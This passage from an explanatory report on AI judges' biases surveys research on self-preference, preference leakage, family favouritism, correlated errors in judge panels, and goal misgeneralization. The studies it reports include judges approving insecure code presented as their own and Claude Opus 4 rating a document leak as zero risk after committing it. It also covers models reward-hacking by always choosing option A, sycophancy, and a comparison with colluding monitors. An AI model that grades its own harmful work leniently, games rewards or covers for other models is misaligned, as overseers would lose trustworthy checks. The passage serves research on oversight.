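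The researchers next had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. If style were the only cause, the preference should have shrunk further. Instead, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying which answer was theirs. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief, meaning that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A clumsy paraphrase could also have weakened the other model's argument, and the human check on quality covered only the synonyms.

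To compare the two influences, each judge chose between its own wrong option, explained by the other model, and the correct option, explained by the judge itself. The two weakest judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, tended to stay with their own option. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option when the explanation was their own. This may mean that style matters more to strong judges, but a strong model may also write a more convincing explanation of a correct answer.

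Rewriting both answers in a third model's style reduced the judge's excess preference for its own text, the opposite of the effect of the judge's own paraphrases. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers to make them more attractive to read. The excess preference of the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Some preference therefore remained even when neither answer was in the judge's usual wording.

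The substitution test helps separate agreement with a wrong answer from self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues applied it to three judges on the same reading task. Llama-4-Scout still picked its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B picked their own wrong answers less often than other models', by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Agreement with a wrong answer could therefore explain these two weak judges' mistakes without any preference for their own text.

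### Signs of recognition inside the model

A model's internal activity can also differ when it reads its own text, even if nobody asks who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is close to zero when the model is almost sure of one token, and about 0.69 when it is evenly split between two. Unlike perplexity, entropy does not depend on which token actually comes next.

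Five chat models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers. The difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in models that had not yet been post-trained.

Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When they changed this signal, the model's uncertainty changed too. Models could also report when someone else had written part of their response, but they used a different mechanism from the surprise signal. The experiments did not involve grading, so they don't show that lower uncertainty leads to a better grade.

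*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) identified a pattern of activity in the model associated with claims of authorship. Strengthening or weakening that pattern could make the model claim or disclaim a text, according to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025). In the chat model, the pattern was only weakly correlated with the probability the model assigned to having written the text, with correlations of around 0.1.

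*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used the same approach on self-preference. Three of four interventions reversed 97% of the biased verdicts they were tested on. But some also reversed many verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen its own answer, so they may have made the judge less likely to choose its own answer in general, not only when that choice was unfair. *Beyond the Surface* found that judges also give more attention weight to the tokens in their own answers. This could be because they recognise the answers as their own, but also because they find the text familiar or agree with it.

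### Grading its own work in the same conversation

The judges discussed so far received every answer as material supplied by a user. In practice, a user may ask a coding assistant whether a change it wrote earlier in the same conversation is safe. That change appears in the assistant's own turn, which identifies the assistant as the author regardless of style.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects grades. They had models write fixes for real software problems, ran tests to see which fixes worked, and asked the models to rate each fix for correctness. In the baseline format, the fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two, the model rated the fix either in the response where it wrote it or in its next response.

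The study measured how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 when every good fix is rated above every bad one.

| Judge and code | How the judge saw the code | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 rating its own code | In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
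| GPT-5 rating its own code | In its previous response | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 rating its own code | In the same response | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code | Presented as its own, in either format | 0.99 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 means that GPT-5 put the bad fix ahead in about 11 of every 100 pairs instead of 1, mainly because it rated bad fixes higher than before, while its ratings of good fixes rose less. Authorship alone did not cause the drop, since GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own code in a new conversation. The format alone did not cause it either, because Claude Sonnet 4 graded GPT-5's code just as well when the conversation presented it as Claude's. The drop appeared when the judge had written the code and the code was also in the judge's part of the conversation.

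This bias can be serious when the work is dangerous. Khullar and colleagues led models to write insecure code by hiding instructions in some of the software. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such code when it was presented as the judge's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

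Telling the judge it had written the code made little difference if the code was in a user's message. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. This seems to conflict with the swapped-label test, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summary labelled with their own name. Those judges were choosing between two short summaries, though, and a label may matter more when the texts are close in quality.

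Khullar and colleagues do not know exactly what causes the leniency. They suggest that training models to act coherently may make them stick to what they have already done. In some computer-use scenarios, the judges were also more lenient toward actions they hadn't written, which the researchers had inserted into the judges' part of the conversation. The experiments were fairly short and simple, so the effect could be larger or smaller in long tasks.

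Khullar and colleagues compare the result to collusion, in which a scheming monitor deliberately overlooks the misconduct of another copy of itself. A judge that is lenient with its own actions can produce the same outcome without scheming. Failures that look like collusion are therefore not decisive evidence of scheming, and they can still occur when scheming has been ruled out.

### What a weak judge is likely to have

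The table ranks the four causes from least to most demanding. The ranking is approximate because no study has tested all four on the same models.

| Cause | What the judge must be able to do | Evidence from weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Predict text | Vicuna-7B, an early open model, had a clear preference for predictable text |
| Agreement with the answer | Form an opinion about the answer, right or wrong | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tended to keep their own option even when another model explained it |
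| Leniency in the same conversation | Follow a conversation and respond to its own earlier part in it | All ten models that Khullar and colleagues tested were lenient in at least some settings, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from that of similar models | Llama 2 could reliably identify its summaries only when the alternative was human |

A weak judge is very likely to favour familiar wording, because language models first learn to predict text. It is also likely to favour answers it agrees with, and because it is wrong more often than a strong judge, it will agree with more wrong answers. Whether it is lenient with its own recent work depends largely on how the developer sets up the review. Self-recognition is the least likely cause of the bias in a weak judge, especially when the other text comes from a similar model.

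None of the four causes requires a plan or a hidden aim. Even self-recognition only requires the judge to classify a text. If a developer showed that the older model had poor situational awareness, that would be some reason to expect little self-recognition, but no reason to expect familiar wording or agreement with a wrong answer to affect its grades less. Those two causes can also affect the older model's grades for the newest model's code, if the two models write similarly or make the same mistakes.

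## Favouring related models and sharing their errors

A developer can avoid self-preference by having a different model do the grading, but the two models may still have a lot in common. In the running example, both come from the same developer, so they probably learned from overlapping data and went through similar training. The newest model may even have learned from text that the older one wrote. The older model could then favour the newest model's work because that work resembles its own. It could also miss a fault without favouring the newest model, because both models lack the same knowledge.

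### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that grade models trained on the judge's own writing. Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. The student picks up the teacher's habits of style and format. If the teacher or a close relative of it later acts as the judge, it may reward those habits, an effect the paper calls preference leakage.

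Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, write answers to 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. They used versions that had not been post-trained, so that the students would not already have another model's tendencies. The teachers then judged students of different teachers against each other on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

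For each student, Li and colleagues compared the win rate its own teacher gave it with the average of the rates from the two teachers in the pairing:

relative excess = (own teacher's win rate − average of both teachers' win rates) ÷ (average of both teachers' win rates)

The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins, each student's average win rate is 50% and the score is 24%.

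With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen students. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, but the score isn't enough to identify which teacher is responsible, because one very biased judge and one neutral judge can produce about the same score as two moderately biased judges.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

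| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the student's training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers, and answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers, but answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
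| Same family, different series (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that a judge's habits can pass through one model into another and still earn a higher grade. If the newest model in the running example never learned from the older one's text, the last row is the closest match, and the effect there is small. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been too inconsistent a judge for a preference to show up clearly. If the developer did use the older model to write training data for the newest, the first three rows are a better guide.

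The score also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. It was 23.6% when students imitated the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. A judge that only supplies grades during training may therefore pass on its preferences less strongly than one that writes examples.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' work. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases. The answers therefore carried traces of the teachers' style, and the judges favoured those traces without recognising their source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell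 from 17.5% to 9.0% (with Gemini 2.0 replacing the older Gemini judge). Removing distinctive formatting had almost the same effect. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

The main experiment had no gold labels, so it doesn't show which teacher's verdicts were right. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which both learned from OpenAI models. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when the human preferred the other answer than when the human preferred the related model's. Some other feature of the related models' answers could have contributed to that difference, but the human judges did not share GPT-4's preference.

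### Favour within a model family

Judges can favour related models even if neither model was deliberately trained to learn from the other. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave extra support to their own families' answers, by 7.6 percentage points for the Yi and Qwen judges, 8.4 for the Gemma judge and 3.4 for the Llama judge. To check whether the favoured answers were better, the researchers had people compare some of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. Adjusting for the human verdicts did not reduce the effect.

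Familiar wording probably explains much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, versus about 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the link between family and preference weakened by 61%. They warn against reading that figure as the share of the bias caused by familiarity, because some other feature could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

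Judges that read images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 12 models captioned 4,500 images and then graded one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were. Four of the models were built on Qwen language models, and when these judged one another, nine of the 12 pairings had above-average scores, compared with the roughly half expected if family made no difference.

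The same study includes a case close to the running example, in which an older model grades its successors. After the adjustments, LLaVA-1.5 rated the captions of two later LLaVA models 1.3 and 1.4 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. One of these reuses a component and some training data from LLaVA-1.5, and the other builds on material from the first. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other. The researchers could not determine why, because companies don't publish enough about how they build and train their models.

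Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large judges graded smaller models from their own families. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge gave its relative a 3.8% higher win rate and the Llama judge gave its relative a 2.6% higher one, but the Qwen judge gave its relative a 2.8% lower one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for related models when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how small parts of a neural network work. The GPT judge gave GPT's descriptions a lower score than the Gemini judge did, 0.48 compared with 0.58. Judges therefore commonly favour related models, but not always, and a developer can't infer the size of the effect from the family name.

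Anthropic has tested whether its models go easier on work that they believe another Claude model did. It often uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, so leniency could hide problems. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the test. Each judge model read transcripts of an AI agent at work and rated how safely the agent had behaved. In some transcripts the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's model.

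Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was measurably more lenient when the prompt named Claude, especially if the prompt also reminded the judge that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient in three of the four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and less than 0.1 and not distinguishable from zero for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In this test, the smaller and cheaper judge was more biased. The test appears again in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

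This test isolates the effect of the label because a different Claude model had produced every transcript. A judge could pass it and still favour Claude's style when nobody mentions the author. Li and colleagues' judges showed a similar preference for their student models.

### Missing the same fault

Suppose the newest model writes code that locks a shared file but doesn't release the lock if an error occurs, and the older model approves it. The older model may have been lenient because the code looked familiar, or it may not recognise that this mistake matters. To find out which, the developer could put the same fault into code by a person or an unrelated model. If the older model catches the fault there, its approval probably depended on the style or the author. If it misses the fault there too, it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, and hiding or changing the author's style would not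 help.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. A "judge" marked another model's answer right if it matched the judge's own. The judge never read any text by the other model, so neither favouritism nor style could affect the grade. Judges still overrated most models that were less accurate than themselves, and some greatly overrated models from the same company. This happened because a judge marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake.

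Judges also underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, because they marked down right answers to questions they had got wrong. The error in the judged accuracy is therefore the difference between two shares of the questions:

inflation = (share on which both give the same wrong answer) − (share on which the model is right and the judge is wrong)

In an invented example, an older model grades a newer one on 100 questions, marking answers right only when they match its own. The newer model is right on 90 questions and the older model on 75, and both are right on 72. On the ten questions that the newer model gets wrong, the older model gives the same wrong answer five times, a different wrong answer twice and the right answer three times. It therefore marks 77 of the newer model's answers right, 13 fewer than it should, so it looks strict. Yet it passes five of the ten wrong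 answers, a false pass rate of 50%.

A real judge reads the explanation as well as the answer, which may help it notice a mistake it would otherwise have made itself. But a judge can give an overall score that is too low and still miss the faults.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong. Overall agreement would be a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

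| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company raised it by only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the gap between average agreement and the random baselines, so a developer that replaces its own older model with another company's may remove only a little of the overlap.

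Company names can also be a poor guide to which models are alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

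CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and 1 is the maximum.

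For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 84 questions, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.54.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The judges had no answer key. They tended to give higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

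Part of that correlation arises because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four judges with at least 32 billion parameters, and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller ones. The smaller judges' marks thus depended more on similarity, which matters for a developer who chooses a weak judge because it can't scheme.

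Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared ignorance could produce the same result without any favouritism, since CAPA is high when two models give the same wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also caution that they have shown only a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

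A second model from the same family can also be misled in the same way as the first. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether an auditor could correct a judge's answers when the prompt contained a misleading cue. Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time when the cue was an appeal to authority, and adding an auditor from its own family raised this to 74%. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four types of cue.

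### More capable models err more alike

Both large studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company, and for architecture and size where they had the data. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, and this effect was larger when the other model was also accurate.

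The cause is unclear. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

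If the trend holds, an older and weaker judge should share a smaller proportion of the newest model's mistakes than another leading model would. This is an advantage of using a weaker judge, but the extra mistakes it makes on its own may outweigh that advantage.

### What shared errors do to a panel

The difference between independent and shared errors is easiest to see when several judges vote. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of items and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

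3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If three judges that are each wrong 10% of the time always err together, their majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time, so the second and third judges don't improve accuracy. The chance that all three are wrong at once is 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 if their errors were independent.

Real panels fall in between. In a simple model, the judges all give the same verdict, right or wrong, on a fraction φ of the items and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then φ, and the majority of three is wrong with probability φ × 10% + (1 − φ) × 2.8%. The same calculation works for nine judges.

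| Correlation between two judges' errors (φ) | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.39 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Adding judges reduces the error rate greatly when φ is zero but very little when φ is high. In this model, the error rate cannot fall below φ × 10%, however many judges are added.

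The value 0.39 comes from a real panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth using a standard formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

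effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items. Kohli calculated that it would have been right on about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent, even after allowing for some items being harder than others. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

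Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine judges with independent errors should almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, which the judges may share more often than they would share a mistake about code. But the result does not depend entirely on such items, because the panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. No one had designed these models to agree, and as Bowkis and colleagues point out, shared training data and methods can correlate AI systems' errors even when none of them is scheming.

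## Goals learned wrongly in training

Models with similar training can share a wrong standard as well as gaps in their knowledge. A judge may learn to reward a feature that accompanied good work in its training data, and keep rewarding it in new work where it no longer indicates quality. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a model performs competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

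A judge with a misgeneralized goal may understand a faulty code change well enough but grade it on something other than correctness, such as how thoroughly the author explained it. An incompetent judge approves the same change because it can't follow the code. A more capable judge would misread code less often but could still have a misgeneralized goal.

### The agent that ignored the coin

The first experimental demonstrations came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored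 the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had never played a level in which going right and reaching the coin differed, so it could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other feature must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. They expect a model to learn the other feature when it is easier to learn than the intended goal.

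The agent became much better at finding the coin when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere.

The system also included a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic is the experiment's closest equivalent to a judge, and it learned a wrong standard too. Across 950 images from the game, it gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

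### How a judge could learn the wrong standard

An AI judge often learns to grade from human preferences or past verdicts. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the judge until its choices match theirs. The better answer may often be longer, better formatted or more confident, because people who know a subject have more to say and less reason to hedge. It may also agree with the reader, since agreement is correct when the reader is right. A judge that favours these features will match many of the human choices without doing the harder work of checking the content.

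The features the judge rewards diverge from quality when it grades work unlike its training data. A stronger model may write long, confident, well-organised answers whether or not they are correct. Selecting outputs with high grades makes this worse, because those outputs tend to have more of whatever the judge rewards. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes this problem in simpler systems. The learned rewards looked close to the true ones on the training data, but optimising for them pushed behaviour outside that data, where the learned rewards were falsely high.

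In the running example, suppose the developer trains its older model on 1,000 past code changes that staff wrote and reviewed. Engineers who tested their changes carefully also tended to write thorough notes, so the older model learns to approve any change with thorough notes. The newest model writes thorough notes for nearly every change, and the older model therefore approves nearly all of them.

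| Invented example | Past changes by staff | Changes by the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes with thorough notes | 760 of 800 | 931 of 950 |
| Faulty changes with thorough notes | 10 of 200 | 49 of 50 |
| Verdicts that match the gold labels | 95% | 93% |
| False pass rate | 5% | 98% |

Overall accuracy barely falls, but the judge now catches only one in 50 faulty changes. A real judge would probably use the code as well as the notes, so its false pass rate would rise less.

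The labels in this example were all correct. If the notes had also misled the staff into approving faulty changes, some labels would have been wrong, and the judge would have learned them accurately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification, in which the goal given to a model is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. As an example, the report cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Misspecification calls for better labels, whereas misgeneralization calls for training cases in which the feature is present without the quality, or the quality without the feature.

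### Which features the training data rewards

Developers rarely publish the data they train their judges on, but some do for open reward models. A reward model is a judge that learns from human choices to score answers, usually to train another model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same public data and three chat models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

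For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), researchers took 100 questions and had a language model write two answers to each, one with the feature exaggerated. Three people compared each pair, as did reward models and chat models. The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, but disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The chat models chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

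Bharadwaj and colleagues then sampled 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten answers, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with a reward model's choice. The researchers conclude that training can turn a slight bias in the data into a strong preference.

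The training data may not be the whole cause. It tilted further toward lists than toward jargon, yet people largely shared the reward models' preference for lists but not the models' preference for jargon. Changing the data did change the models' preferences, however. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, the models' average disagreement with people fell by about 7 percentage points, though much of it remained.

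Agreement with the user is an especially good candidate for misgeneralization because it is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) measured this agreement in three collections of human choices. An AI grader, which matched human labels on about 92% of a test sample, rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

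| Dataset | Gap overall (points) | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Two of the three datasets reward agreement mainly where agreement makes sense. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward, which would be goal misgeneralization. But Chatbot Arena users also preferred agreement when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. If a judge learned to favor agreement from those choices, the error would come from the training data rather than from how the judge generalized.

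A rubric can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage inappropriate agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model with a judge whose rubric either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common with rubrics that emphasised the values than with rubrics that suppressed them. For values chosen at random, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

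### Answers recast as lists

*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases in cases where judges and people disagree, whereas most tests of judges begin with a list of suspected biases. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers used 1,830 clear disagreements from five public preference datasets. To measure how strongly each feature they found affected the judge, they altered answers in cases where the judge and people had agreed and counted how often the judge's choice changed.

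Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of choices on average across the judges and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. Rewriting them to focus on implementation reversed 19.6% on average, compared with 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. In a separate test, changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's choices.

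The judge had agreed with people about the original answers, so each reversal departs from a verdict that people shared. Some reversals may still be reasonable, since turning an answer into a comprehensive list can add useful content as well as bullet points. Any rewrite could also reverse a close verdict. But rewriting answers as narratives reversed far fewer choices, so rewriting alone is unlikely to explain most of the effect of lists.

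In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) likewise found that style affected five judges from four developers far more than position did. A developer that corrects for position bias by showing each pair in both orders may therefore leave a larger style bias in place, because swapping the order doesn't affect a judge that always picks the answer with a list.

These experiments show what judges reward but not how they came to reward it. GPT-4o's preference for lists could come from human choices that favoured lists, from correct choices in which the better answers also tended to use lists, or from an earlier stage of training. Strictly speaking, only the second would be goal misgeneralization. To show that training on correct labels can produce such a preference, researchers have to control the training themselves.

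### A correct answer followed by the wrong choice

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a test similar to CoinRun for language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always A, and trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,266 of them. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn every reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled, and compared them with models that had trained on shuffled options.

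| Model | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, answer always A | Chose A, normal training | Chose A, answer always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but the Llama model did not, even though it is bigger than some of them. Developers therefore can't rely on size alone to prevent the problem.

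Some of the models that used the shortcut reached the correct number in their written reasoning but then chose option A, which gave a different number. A program that compared the numbers found this in 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while an AI judge found it in 66%. The judge may overcount, because it also flagged 22% of the answers from the smallest Qwen model after normal training, while the program flagged 1.5%. Even the program's 19% figure shows that part of the failure was in choosing the option, not in solving the problem.

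The shortcut of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after the biased training, up from 27%. On another question, which offered a harmful option and an honest one, the model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Later training on shuffled options fixed some models, but others kept choosing A on unrelated questions. In two of three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on those questions about 84% of the time.

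These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a pairwise judge also reads some material and replies with a letter. Some evidence suggests that judges can contain better information than their verdicts use. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a probe, a simple formula that predicts the right verdict from a judge's internal activity, fitted with 256 human labels. On LLMBar, a test in which surface features can mislead the judge, the probe scored 0.774, compared with 0.437 for the judges' own verdicts.

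This could mean that the judges detect quality but grade on something else, as goal misgeneralization would predict. But the labels came from the same kind of test, so the probe may have learned to discount whichever features were misleading there. The wider results are consistent with both explanations. A probe fitted on 49 judges and applied to a new one improved agreement with people by 7.7 points on LLMBar, but slightly reduced it on two tests with less misleading material.

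### Habits or goals

"Goal" may be too strong a word for any of this. A judge that favours lists may simply have a habit of giving higher grades when the input contains one. Or it may have learned to look for something broader, such as signs of effort, of which lists are only the most common. Both explanations fit familiar cases but predict different grades in new ones.

| New situation | Habit of rewarding lists | Goal of rewarding apparent effort |
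|---|---|---|
| A faulty change comes with a long test log, a format absent from the judge's training | The log makes no difference | The grade rises |
| A faulty change comes with a short list of irrelevant points | The grade rises | The grade rises little or not at all |
| The judge writes a rubric for an unfamiliar kind of task | The rubric may ask for lists, but not for other signs of effort | The rubric rewards many signs of effort |

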